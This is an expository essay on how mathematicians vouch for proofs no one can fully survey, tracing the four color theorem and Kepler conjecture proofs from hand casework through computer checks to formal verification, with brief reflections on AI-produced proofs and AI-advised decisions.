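# Vouching for results no one can survey: what computer-assisted and interactive proofs show, and where AI decisions differ

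## What does it mean to vouch for a result that no one can survey?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions never share a color. Part of the checking took over a thousand hours on a computer, and no person could have redone that part by hand. Mathematicians complained about the proof but came to accept the theorem.

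Mathematicians now rely on theorems whose proofs nobody has read from end to end. Computer scientists have devised *interactive proofs*, in which a weak party questions a far stronger one to find out, with a small and known chance of error, whether the stronger party's claim is true. In both cases people vouch for a result without having followed all the reasoning behind it. Whether they are entitled to do so depends first on what a proof is, and then on what they checked.

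### Proofs for people and proofs for machines

A mathematical proof derives a statement from axioms, or from statements already proved, by steps that cannot lead from a true statement to a false one. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. In *Formal Proof* (2008), the mathematician Thomas Hales dates the era of computer proof from 1954, when a machine at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton proved this theorem.

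The argument assumes that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). This follows from the distributive law, which needs its own proof, but no reader minds that the proof is missing. Mathematicians leave such gaps throughout journal proofs, skipping routine steps and assuming an enormous amount of background. In geometry and topology, they often appeal to intuitions that a trained reader could turn into a stricter argument if pressed.

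A *formal proof* leaves nothing out. Its author writes it in an exact logical language which, as Harrison (2008) explains, allows only a fixed repertoire of steps, so that a purely mechanical procedure can check each one. Even 1 + 1 = 2 then takes some work. Write S(n) for the successor of n, the next number after it, and define 1 as S(0) and 2 as S(1). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof is the chain

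1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2,

in which every equality is either a definition or an application of one of the two rules. A program with no notion of what a number is can confirm it by comparing symbols.

For a long time mathematicians regarded formal proofs as possible only in principle. Bourbaki, the French group that set out to rebuild mathematics on set theory, called writing them in full "absolutely unrealizable", and had some reason to. Hales cites a calculation that the number 1 alone takes over four trillion of Bourbaki's basic symbols. Formal proofs became practical with better-designed logical systems and *proof assistants*, which are programs for writing and checking them. HOL Light, the one Hales describes, rests on ten rules of inference and three axioms, and its users build on a shared library of previously proved results. But a formal proof is still much longer and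 less intuitive than the journal proof it starts from, so it is harder for a person to read even though a machine can check it more easily.

Philosophers disagree about how journal proofs relate to formal ones. On the Standard View, a journal proof justifies its theorem only if somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, think this has the dependence backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so the good fit between the two shows that the logicians succeeded, but doesn't explain why the original arguments are valuable. They think that value lies in what people learn by making, refining and reading proofs. More important here, Jeremy Avigad, a prominent defender of the Standard View, agrees with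 them that some well-known computer-generated proofs do poorly at helping people understand.

### Surveying a proof

To *survey* a proof is to read all of it and see for oneself that each step follows. A proof is *unsurveyable* if no person can do this, whether because it is too long or because part of it exists only as a program's execution.

This use of "survey" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* that a proof must be surveyable, meaning roughly that people can take it in. According to Mühlhölzer, in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (2006), he meant only that people can reproduce the proof with certainty, as they would copy a picture, whether or not they understand it. Floyd, in *“Surveyability” in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (2023), traces the idea back to the mathematician David Hilbert and also finds it in Alan Turing's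 analysis of computation, which requires symbols that a person can recognize at a glance. How easily people recognize symbols depends on the notation. Hardly anyone can tell a row of ten strokes from a row of eleven without counting, but the numerals 10 and 11 are easy to tell apart. Wittgenstein used this point against those who hoped to found arithmetic on logic or set theory, since the proofs in their systems grow into patterns that nobody can reliably copy or compare.

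The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko brought the word into the argument over the four color theorem. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, find him using it sometimes for taking a proof in at a glance, sometimes for verifying it step by step, and sometimes for doing its calculations by hand. They suggest borrowing a distinction between *local* surveyability, the capacity to verify the steps, and *global* surveyability, the capacity to grasp that those steps are sufficient to prove the theorem. An expert may have only the global kind, and see why the four color theorem must hold if all the special cases come out right, but be unable to go through them all. Surveying, as defined above, requires the local kind for the whole proof, from the first line to the last.

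Büttner, in *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017), interprets Wittgenstein as holding that only a surveyable proof can be called a "proof", and objects that people do not in fact use the word that way. The later history of the four color theorem supports this objection, since mathematicians still call its proof a proof even though no one can survey it.

### Knowing, understanding, checking, vouching

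If surveying is out of reach, it helps to ask what else a person may have in relation to a result. There are at least four things:

1. knowledge that the result is true;
2. understanding of why it is true;
3. the ability to check it;
4. standing to *vouch* for it, that is, to assure others that it is correct and accept being answerable if it is not.

A mathematician who surveys a short proof usually ends up with all four at once, which is why they are easy to run together.

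Researchers routinely rely on results they haven't checked. Hales's example is Frederick Almgren's "Big Paper", a 1,728-page work which shows, roughly, that soap bubbles are smooth in higher dimensions too. Working through the proof would take at least a year, so Hales asks what would justify citing it, and whether the reputations of the author and editors are enough. In *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the Simons Foundation describes a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

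The difference between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why has become a more pressing matter. William Thurston, a leading geometer whom Weatherall and Wolfson quote, thought the controversy over the four color theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth. People wanted to understand the proof, and it gave them only the knowledge that the theorem holds. The same problem arose on a larger scale in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had produced the proof with the AI system Claude, in 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) argue that once the proof was certified, mathematicians could state publicly their grounds for accepting the theorem,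 but they did not yet have an account of why the argument works or which ideas in it matter. By understanding, they mean a grasp of how a body of ideas fits together, clear enough that one can ask questions about it. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) makes a similar observation about an AI-generated formal proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. There can be every reason to trust the certificate and still no illuminating account of the mechanism.

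Unlike the other three, vouching is something a person does toward other people. In *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, Avigad uses the word this way when he explains that Hales sought a formal proof of his own theorem because reviewers lacked the resources to go over the computer code and vouch for its correctness. The Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), where they wrote "We hereby certify" and listed their reasons. If the theorem turns out to be false, everyone will know whom to ask and which of the stated reasons to examine first. Someone who read about the theorem in the news may be just as convinced of it, and rightly, but has nothing to add to the assurance.

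### A multiplication and its check

A much smaller case shows how checking can do without understanding. Suppose a calculator gives

4,738 × 6,293 = 29,816,234.

An old test called *casting out nines* can check the product of 4,738 and 6,293. You add up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit remains. For 4,738 this gives 22 and then 4, and for 6,293 it gives 20 and then 2. You then multiply the 4 by the 2 to get 8. The digits of the answer add up to 35 and then to 8, which matches, so the answer passes.

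A child can learn this test in a few minutes and use it to reject a faulty answer without knowing why it works. It works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave remainder 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The product of two numbers also leaves the same remainder as the product of their remainders, since (9m + a)(9n + b) equals a multiple of 9 plus ab.

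The check also misses some errors. If the user copies the answer down as 29,816,324, with two digits swapped, the digits still add up to 35 and the wrong answer passes. It is too large by 90, and casting out nines misses every error that is a multiple of 9. Swapping two neighboring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, so the check never catches this very common mistake. If errors were random, it would miss only about one in nine.

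Repeating the test does not help either. Wittgenstein asked, about reworking a multiplication, "Would the certainty really be greater for being checked twenty times?" For casting out nines it would not, because the swapped digits will pass every time. Adding a different test is more useful. Division by 11 exposes any swap of two unequal neighboring digits, and an error that passes both tests must be a multiple of 99.

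### Prover and verifier

The errors so far have been honest ones, but an answer can also come from someone who may want to deceive. Computer scientists call the powerful, untrusted party that makes a claim the *prover* and the weaker party that tests it the *verifier*. Casting out nines gives the verifier no protection against a dishonest prover who knows the test is coming, because the prover can add 9 to the true answer and the wrong result will still pass.

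The verifier can do better by keeping the test secret until the prover has committed to an answer of at most eight digits. The verifier then picks one of the 143 prime numbers between 100 and 1,000 at random and compares remainders on division by that prime instead of 9. A wrong answer passes only if the chosen prime divides the error. The error is smaller than 100 million, and no such number has more than three of these primes as factors, because even the four smallest (101, 103, 107 and 109) multiply to over 121 million. So a wrong answer, however it was chosen, passes with probability at most 3/143, or about 2 percent. If the verifier picks a prime at random again and repeats the comparison, the probability of passing both tests is below one in two thousand. This saves hardly any work over doing the multiplication with four-digit numbers, but it saves a great deal with much longer numbers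 and suitably larger primes.

This procedure has two properties that any such test needs. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted; here the right answer passes whichever prime the verifier draws. *Soundness* means that the verifier never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated small probability. Casting out nines is complete, but it has no soundness against a prover who knows the test in advance. The 2 percent comes from the verifier's random choice, so it holds however errors arise and whatever the prover intends.

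Even a perfect test can't show that the user asked the right question. If the user meant to multiply 4,783 by 6,293 but typed 4,738, the calculator's answer will pass every check and still be useless. A *specification* is the exact statement against which we check a proof, a program or a decision, and the check can be no better than the specification. This is a serious matter in mathematics because a theorem's specification includes the definition of every term in it. Hales prints the computer-readable statement of the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The statement takes only a few lines, but he points out that the complete specification would also have to list all the definitions back to the primitive symbols. Checking with a kernel or a prime number can't show whether those definitions mean what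 people intended. Weatherall and Wolfson quote the geometer Yuri Manin, who thought the main difficulty in checking proofs was working out what an author wants to say, rather than whether it is correct.

AI has made this question urgent both in mathematics and outside it. Hadari and Koberda describe how OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts on a single day in October 2026, far faster than mathematicians could absorb them, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the prospect of AI-made technology that people can test and use before they have the concepts to understand why it works. The same could happen with decisions. Suppose a hospital follows an AI system's advice about which patients to operate on first, and nobody on the staff can follow how the system reached it. The hospital still has to answer to the patients, so somebody there is vouching for the advice, knowingly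 or not. The people who certified the Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement to check the proof against, but nobody has written one for who should have surgery first, and it is far from clear that anyone could.

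## How was the four color theorem proved, and why was it accepted?

The theorem says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions have different colors, provided each region is in one piece. Regions count as neighbors only if they share a stretch of border, so Utah and New Mexico, which touch at a corner, may have the same color. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he needed only four colors for the counties of England, and wondered whether the same was true of every map. There are infinitely many maps, so no computer can check them all. Appel and Haken used one to finish an argument that others had been developing for a century, and most of its ideas are simple enough to work through by hand.

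The shapes of the regions don't matter, so we can replace the map with a graph that has a dot, or *vertex*, in each region and a line, or *edge*, between the dots of neighboring regions. This graph is *planar*, meaning it can be drawn with no crossing edges, and the task is to color its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same color. Adding edges can only make this harder, so it is enough to prove the theorem for *triangulations*, in which every face, including the outside, is a triangle. The *degree* of a vertex is the number of its neighbors.

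Every known proof begins by supposing that the theorem is false, so that there is a smallest triangulation that needs a fifth color. To reach a contradiction, we draw up a finite list of *configurations*, which are small clusters of vertices with given degrees. The list has to be *unavoidable*, meaning that any triangulation that might be a smallest counterexample contains at least one configuration from it. Each configuration also has to be *reducible*, meaning that if we remove it and color the rest of the graph with four colors, which is possible because the rest is smaller, we can always turn that coloring into a four-coloring of the whole graph. The graph was therefore not a counterexample.

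### Kempe's proof of 1879

The barrister Alfred Kempe published the first supposed proof. He got his list from Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, for the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. In a triangulation every face has three edges and every edge borders two faces, so 3F = 2E, and the formula becomes 2E = 6V − 12. The degrees of all the vertices also add up to 2E, because each edge is counted twice, so the average degree is under six and some vertex must have degree five or less.

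Kempe then tried to show that any such vertex is reducible. He removed the vertex, colored the rest with four colors, and put it back. If its neighbors use only three colors, the fourth is free. Suppose instead that it has four neighbors, colored red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. The vertices that can be reached from the red neighbor by passing only through red and green ones form a *Kempe chain*. Exchanging red and green throughout this chain never gives adjacent vertices the same color. If the chain does not include the green neighbor, the exchange turns the red neighbor green and frees red. If it does, it separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one, since a blue-yellow chain cannot cross it. Exchanging blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbor then frees blue.

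If the five neighbors use all four colors, one color appears twice. Suppose they are red, blue, red, green and yellow in order. If no blue-green chain connects the blue neighbor to the green one, or no blue-yellow chain connects it to the yellow one, a single exchange frees blue. Otherwise both chains exist, and each cuts off one of the red neighbors. Kempe turned the red neighbor behind the blue-green chain yellow by exchanging red and yellow there, and turned the other green by exchanging red and green behind the blue-yellow chain, which freed red. In 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that these two exchanges can fail when done together, although each works alone. The blue-green and blue-yellow chains can cross at a shared blue vertex, and then a yellow vertex in the red-yellow chain may lie next to a green vertex in the red-green chain, so the exchanges turn two adjacent vertices red.

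Kempe's proof was short enough for any mathematician to check in full, yet its error went unnoticed for eleven years. Heawood rescued enough of the argument to show that five colors always suffice. Peter Tait's proof, published in 1880, relied on an assumption about planar graphs that William Tutte refuted only in 1946. So before the computer proofs appeared, mathematicians had already seen readable proofs of this theorem turn out to be wrong.

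### Discharging

Since nobody could show that a vertex of degree five is reducible, later mathematicians replaced it with larger configurations. In an early example from 1904, Paul Wernicke showed that a triangulation with no vertex of degree four or less must contain either two neighboring vertices of degree five or a vertex of degree five next to one of degree six (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*).

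The neatest way to prove this is *discharging*, a method due to the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch. Each vertex of degree d starts with a charge of 6 − d, so degree five gets +1, degree six gets 0, degree seven gets −1, and so on. Because the degrees add up to 6V − 12, the total charge is 12. Suppose that neither of Wernicke's configurations occurs. Then all the neighbors of a degree-five vertex have degree seven or more. Each degree-five vertex sends a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbors, which brings its own charge down to zero. A degree-seven vertex would have to receive charge from six neighbors to become positive, but then two of those six would be next to each other, which we have ruled out. Vertices of higher degree start further below zero and stay there. No vertex ends with a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

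This proof has one rule for moving charge, and a reader can check it in a few minutes. Longer lists need more rules, each with its own exceptions, so the number of cases grows.

### The Birkhoff diamond

In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff showed that a cluster of four vertices of degree five, now known as the Birkhoff diamond, is reducible. A ring of six vertices, numbered 1 to 6 in order, surrounds the four inner vertices A, B, C and D. A touches ring vertices 6, 1 and 2; B touches 2 and 3; C touches 3, 4 and 5; and D touches 5 and 6. Edges also join every pair of inner vertices except A and C.

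If we remove the diamond from a supposed smallest counterexample, four colors are enough for what remains. There are 732 ways to color the ring, but only 31 if we ignore which color is which. Birkhoff had to show that he could fill in the diamond for each of the 31, using Kempe exchanges outside it if necessary. Sixteen need no exchanges. For instance, if the ring is red, yellow, red, green, red, green, then A and C can be blue, B green and D yellow.

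The other fifteen need more work, and one of them looks deceptively easy. Suppose the ring alternates between red and green. Every inner vertex touches both colors and so has to be blue or yellow, but A, B and D are all neighbors of one another and need three colors between them. We therefore have to change the ring, and what we can change depends on the chains outside it:

- Suppose a red-blue chain joins 3 to 5 and a green-yellow chain joins 2 to 6. The red-blue chain cuts 4 off from the other green ring vertices, and the green-yellow chain cuts 1 off from the other red ones. We can turn 4 yellow and 1 blue, and then color A red, B blue, C green and D yellow. Kempe's mistake cannot recur here, because the two exchanges have no color in common.
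- If no red-blue chain joins 3 to 5, then 1 is linked to at most one of them, and we can turn the other blue without affecting the rest of the ring. If it is 3, A and C can be yellow, B red and D blue. If it is 5, the mirror image works.
- If no green-yellow chain joins 2 to 6, we can turn one of those two yellow in the same way. This gives the easy coloring from the previous paragraph, or its mirror image.

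A configuration is *D-reducible* if every coloring of the ring around it can be extended to the configuration itself, either at once or after a series of color exchanges. Heesch also used a shortcut, *C-reducibility*, which modifies the graph so that fewer ring colorings can arise.

The procedure is mechanical, but the number of colorings roughly triples with each vertex added to the ring, from 2,461 for a ring of ten to 199,291 for a ring of fourteen. In the 1960s E. F. Moore constructed a map with no reducible configuration of ring size eleven or less, so any successful list must include a configuration of ring size twelve or more. A ring of twelve has 22,144 colorings. The computer scientist Richard Lipton notes in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that checking even one of the graphs seems to be beyond a person, let alone the whole list. Appel and Haken estimated that someone working 40-hour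 weeks would need about five years to go through the computer output for one of the harder configurations.

Even experts could be wrong about a single configuration. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if one configuration of ring size fourteen were D-reducible. Heesch recognized it from his list of D-reducible configurations. Shimamoto cautiously had it tested again, and after 26 hours of computing it turned out not to be D-reducible.

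### Appel and Haken's proof

By then Heesch had collected thousands of reducible configurations and hoped to assemble an unavoidable list from them. Haken instead looked first for an unavoidable list whose members were likely to be reducible, using the obstacles to reducibility that Heesch had identified as a guide, and left most of the testing for later. Appel, an experienced programmer, joined him in 1972, and a graduate student, John Koch, wrote an efficient reducibility test. If a configuration took too long to test, they dropped it and changed the discharging rules to produce others.

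Wilson reports that the final procedure had 487 discharging rules. Appel and Haken had used computers to explore, but they carried out the final version by hand, going through about 10,000 neighborhoods of positively charged vertices. The computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility, which took about 1,200 hours. The proof therefore relied on both extensive casework by hand and a computation too long to do without a machine.

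The human part of the proof had many errors at first. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month on its 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typographical. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken was encouraged by how easily the repairs went. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he and Appel could usually replace it with others, and they came to think they had many thousands of proofs. Lipton, who heard Haken say much the same at Yale, compares the proof to a bridge built stronger than it needs to be. This redundancy is a good reason to think the theorem would survive scattered errors, but it would help less if a fault in the program made it accept hundreds of bad configurations.

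Appel and Haken wanted the most knowledgeable referees available. Frank Allaire refereed the computer part. He had been close to a proof of his own, and Haken considered his reducibility methods much better than theirs. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging, and Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going through it with him step by step. Heesch sent Haken his own list of 2,669 reducible configurations, with supporting data. Other people could therefore compare the computer's work with results from their own programs, but they could check the discharging only by reading it. The paper appeared in December 1977 with 1,482 configurations, down from 1,936 after repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones were removed. A microfiche held another 450 pages of diagrams and explanations.

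The proof had a mixed reception. When Haken presented it in Toronto in 1976, the audience applauded politely. Many of the mathematicians there were uneasy about the computer's role, suggested that an error might be buried in the printouts, and hoped for a much shorter proof. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, the New York Times at first refused to report the proof, on the grounds that proofs of this theorem were always false. One department head would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. Philosophers soon began to argue about whether the result was a proof at all.

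In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, found a mistake in the discharging, a part of the proof that people had checked. Haken corrected it in two weeks, but it caused more talk than any other error, and rumors spread that the proof had collapsed. Appel and Haken answered the rumors in a 1986 article and then in a 741-page book, *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable* (1989), which corrected every known error and printed the contents of the microfiche. Wilson reports that nobody has found anything significant wrong apart from Schmidt's discovery, a drawing error in one configuration and some misprints.

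### A second proof, with public programs

In 1993 the graph theorists Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas were still uneasy and set out to convince themselves that the theorem was true. They tried to read Appel and Haken's proof but gave up after about a week. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) explain in *The Four-Colour Theorem* that they could accept the computer part as perhaps "a necessary evil". The part meant for human readers disturbed them more, because it was so complicated that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it.

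So Robertson and colleagues spent a year on their own proof. It follows the same strategy, with 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules, and the largest ring still has fourteen vertices. The main change is in the check that the list of configurations is unavoidable. They wrote this part in a formal style that a person could go through in a few months and a computer in a few minutes. They also made their programs and data public so that skeptical readers could run the whole check, and Gašper Fijavž wrote independent programs for it.

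In 1976, many mathematicians assumed that the computer was the least reliable part of the proof. Twenty years later, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas had a computer do more of the work to make the proof more trustworthy. This was reasonable, because people lose concentration when they work through many cases. But readers still had to trust that programs written specially for this theorem did what the paper claimed, and that the paper's reasoning from their output to the theorem was correct.

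### Gonthier's formal proof

The French computer scientist Georges Gonthier dealt with both problems by formalizing the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. Wilson dates the successful check to September 2004, though 2005 is the year usually given. Gonthier started from the 1997 proof. He first had to define "map" and "four-colorable" in Coq's language, then wrote about 60,000 lines of formal proof.

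Gonthier's proof still required large computations. He used Coq to write the program that tests reducibility and to prove that every configuration it accepts is reducible. Coq then ran the program. Readers no longer had to check the code themselves, because its correctness was one of the theorems in the proof. Coq also checked the discharging and all the reasoning about planar graphs that earlier authors had written in prose.

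That left fewer things to trust. People still had to trust Coq, especially the kernel that accepts or rejects each step, and the compiler and hardware it depends on. They also had to trust the specification, since a wrong definition of "map" would give a valid proof of a different theorem. Toft and Jensen point out in *Problem 2.1* that Coq has an advantage over the earlier programs. It checks mathematical proofs in general, so people who have never thought about the four color theorem use it every day, and any of them might find a flaw.

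### What people had accepted, and when

The formal proof did not decide the matter for most mathematicians. Gonthier himself, in *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (2008), suggests that the controversy had perhaps already died down with the 1989 book and the simpler proof by Robertson's team. Someone who accepted the theorem in 1977 was relying on Appel and Haken's care, on two expert referees and on the ease of replacing a bad configuration. From the 1990s, people could rely instead on programs that anyone could run, and after Gonthier, on a general-purpose checker and a few definitions. At every stage a person could survey the strategy and see why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would be enough to prove the theorem, but the evidence that such a list existed changed.

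Lipton thinks the best way to be sure of a proof is to see other people use it, generalize it and prove the result again, and this has happened several times with the four color theorem. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, gave a proof that uses 2,822 configurations and needs no C-reducibility. These proofs all follow Heesch's strategy, so they are not fully independent. But a mistake in one team's list of configurations or program would not carry over to a team that had built its own, and the strategy they share is the part people can check.

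The newest proof, unlike Gonthier's, was not checked with a proof assistant. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result than the theorem itself. Earlier proofs guarantee one place in the graph where a reduction is possible, while this one guarantees a number of places proportional to the size of the graph, which allows a much faster coloring method. The proof uses 8,202 configurations, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), and more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighborhoods, which programs sort into manageable groups. The checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores.

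Inoue and colleagues ask readers to verify the algorithms as they would any other mathematics, then compare the C++ code with the published pseudocode, and then run it. They decided against a formal proof because it would require an accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries, and the computation is much larger than Gonthier's. So although the four color theorem itself no longer depends on code written specifically for its proof, a mathematician who relies on their stronger result has to trust such code, much as readers did in 1997.

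## Why could referees not certify the Kepler proof, and what did formal verification add?

Referees accepted Appel and Haken's proof. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced a proof about packing balls that relied even more heavily on computers. Twelve referees worked on this one for years and then gave up. Hales responded by organizing a formal proof, which took until 2014.

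In a 1611 booklet on snowflakes, Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, now known as the *face-centered cubic packing*. The pattern repeats in cubes, with a ball centered at each corner and in the middle of each face. An eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball lie inside the cube, so the cube contains the equivalent of 8/8 + 6/2 = 4 balls. The balls touch along the diagonal of each face, so if their radius is 1, the diagonal is 4 units long and the cube has side 2√2 and volume 16√2. Four balls have volume 16π/3, so they fill π/√18 of the cube, or about 74 percent. Infinitely many other packings are equally dense, and the hard part is to prove that no packing, however irregular, is denser.

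### The 1998 proof

In a dense packing, a ball can fill more than 74 percent of the region of space that lies closer to its center than to any other. Twelve balls can be placed around a central one so that its region is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball then fills over 75 percent of it. The conjecture therefore cannot be proved by showing that every ball fills at most 74 percent of its region. Regular dodecahedra do not fit together to fill space, so tight packing in one place always leaves looser packing nearby, and a proof has to account for both. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that much of the effort went into finding a good way to divide up space. The division he and Ferguson chose reduced the problem to a single ball and its near neighbors, and left calculations that the computers of the time could only just finish.

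They recorded each arrangement of neighbors as a planar graph, with a vertex for each neighboring ball and an edge between balls that are close together. A counterexample to Kepler's conjecture would have to produce a graph that satisfies a long list of conditions. Hales called such graphs *tame*, and a program produced a list of them with over 5,000 entries.

Hales and Ferguson then had to show that none of the graphs could come from a real arrangement of balls. The distances and angles in such an arrangement obey complicated nonlinear conditions, which they loosened into linear ones. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017) give a toy example in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Write y for x², so that x + y ≤ 3 and y ≥ 4, and then drop the requirement that y equals x². Dropping it can only add solutions, so if the linear conditions have none, neither do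 the original ones. The 1998 proof used about 100,000 *linear programs*, which are larger problems of this kind.

The proof also needed about a thousand inequalities, most of them in as many as six variables because a tetrahedron has six edges. Hales and Ferguson proved these by *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges of numbers. Suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x between 1 and 2. Over that range arctan x is at most 1.11, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.11 = −0.11, which doesn't show that it is positive. If we split the range at 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.983 on the lower half, so the difference is at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017. On the upper half it is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39. These two short calculations prove the inequality for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range. The proof remains valid despite rounding if the computer always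 rounds in the direction that makes the range wider.

### Twelve referees

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked Hales to submit the proof. Most journals use one to three referees for a paper, but MacPherson appointed a dozen, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth in Budapest. He had reason to be careful, because earlier in the decade Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley had published a proof of the same conjecture, and Hales had answered it with explicit counterexamples.

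Much of the reviewing took place in a seminar at Eötvös University that ran for three years. The referees reconstructed the thinking behind each step, tested specific claims and did some computer experiments. Everything they tested was essentially correct. In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify it. MacPherson wrote to Hales that they never would, because "they have run out of energy".

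When a referee endorses a proof, the editor can normally assume that a competent person has read the argument and judged it correct. Few referees check every line, but they can work through any step that worries them until they are satisfied, and the editor relies on them to do so. In the Kepler proof, many steps existed only as runs of a program. Rerunning the programs would show that they gave the same output, but the referees also needed to know that the programs computed what the proof required.

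Hales, Harrison and colleagues explain in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* why the code was very hard to check. Hales had posted over 50,000 lines in Java, C++, Mathematica and other languages. Ferguson had done many of the calculations separately, in 137,000 lines of C with a lot of repetition. The four color proof by Robertson's team used fewer than 3,000 lines. The Kepler calculations had taken four years and thousands of runs, and readers could not always find the ones they wanted. For example, the published proof cites a calculation labeled CALC-821707685, but a search for that label on the website finds nothing. Many time-saving tricks were not explained in comments. In at least 400 places the code changed how the processor rounded numbers, and each change affected every later calculation.

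Hales and Ferguson had compared the results of their separate programs, which is good evidence against programming errors but weaker evidence against a mistake in the mathematics that both programs followed.

The figure of 99 percent expressed the referees' confidence and was not calculated. One can calculate how much confidence the multiplication test with a secret prime justifies, but spot checks on a long proof offer no such guarantee. If one of a thousand inequalities were false, a referee who checked 900 of them at random would still miss it one time in ten, and that one error could be enough to break the proof.

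### What the *Annals* agreed to publish

In 2003 the editors planned to print the paper with a note warning that proofs of this kind may be impossible to review in full. They later adopted a general policy, and *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reported that the journal considered the computer parts of such proofs essentially uncheckable. The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005, and the full version appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales submitted it.

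The policy on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page divides a computer-assisted proof into two parts. Referees check the human part "in the traditional manner". They might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine the authors' precautions against errors, such as using interval arithmetic to control rounding errors and repeating calculations in case the computer itself goes wrong. The editors also want "transparent surveyable code", meaning that an interested person can readily check that the code is "essentially operating as claimed". This is a much weaker requirement than a surveyable proof. The journal vouches for the human argument and the authors' precautions, and readers who want more assurance have to examine the code and output, which the journal keeps online.

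Other publishers have since issued similar guidelines. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) call for enough detail that experts can validate the proof and independent researchers can examine the calculations. The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) requires authors to comment their code properly and make it available. AI has now raised the question of responsibility more directly. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require authors to declare any use of AI and identify any idea or proof it contributed. They allow only humans to be authors and require them to take full responsibility.

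### Flyspeck

Hales was not satisfied with referees being 99 percent certain of his proof. In January 2003 he announced a project to prove the theorem formally, and called it Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He estimated that it would take twenty person-years of work, which was about right. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work, and on August 10, 2014 the team announced that they had finished.

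They began by rewriting the proof. When Hales spelled out the original in the detail a formal proof needs, the text grew to nearly 600 pages and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a different way of dividing up space, which made the text much shorter but required more computing. Hales adopted it and published the new proof as a book, which he called a blueprint.

The blueprint's central claim is that in a packing of balls of radius 1, a weighted count of the balls near any given ball is never more than 12. The count covers balls whose centers are no more than 2.52 from the given ball's center. A ball counts as 1 if it touches the given ball, 0 if it is at distance 2.52, and in proportion if it is in between. In the face-centered cubic packing every ball touches exactly twelve others, so the total is 12. The team used HOL Light to formalize the text that derives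 Kepler's conjecture from this claim and most of the text that proves the claim. The rest consisted of computations of the same three kinds as in 1998.

**Graphs.** Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow classified the tame graphs in another proof assistant, Isabelle. They rewrote Hales's Java program in Isabelle's logic, proved that it could not miss a tame graph, then ran it and confirmed that every graph it produced was on the list. Under the blueprint's definition of "tame", the program went through about two billion graphs and the list had 18,762. The work exposed a bug in how the Java program handled symmetry. The faulty code never ran in the original proof, so the 1998 list was complete, but the bug caused an early draft of the blueprint to miss two graphs.

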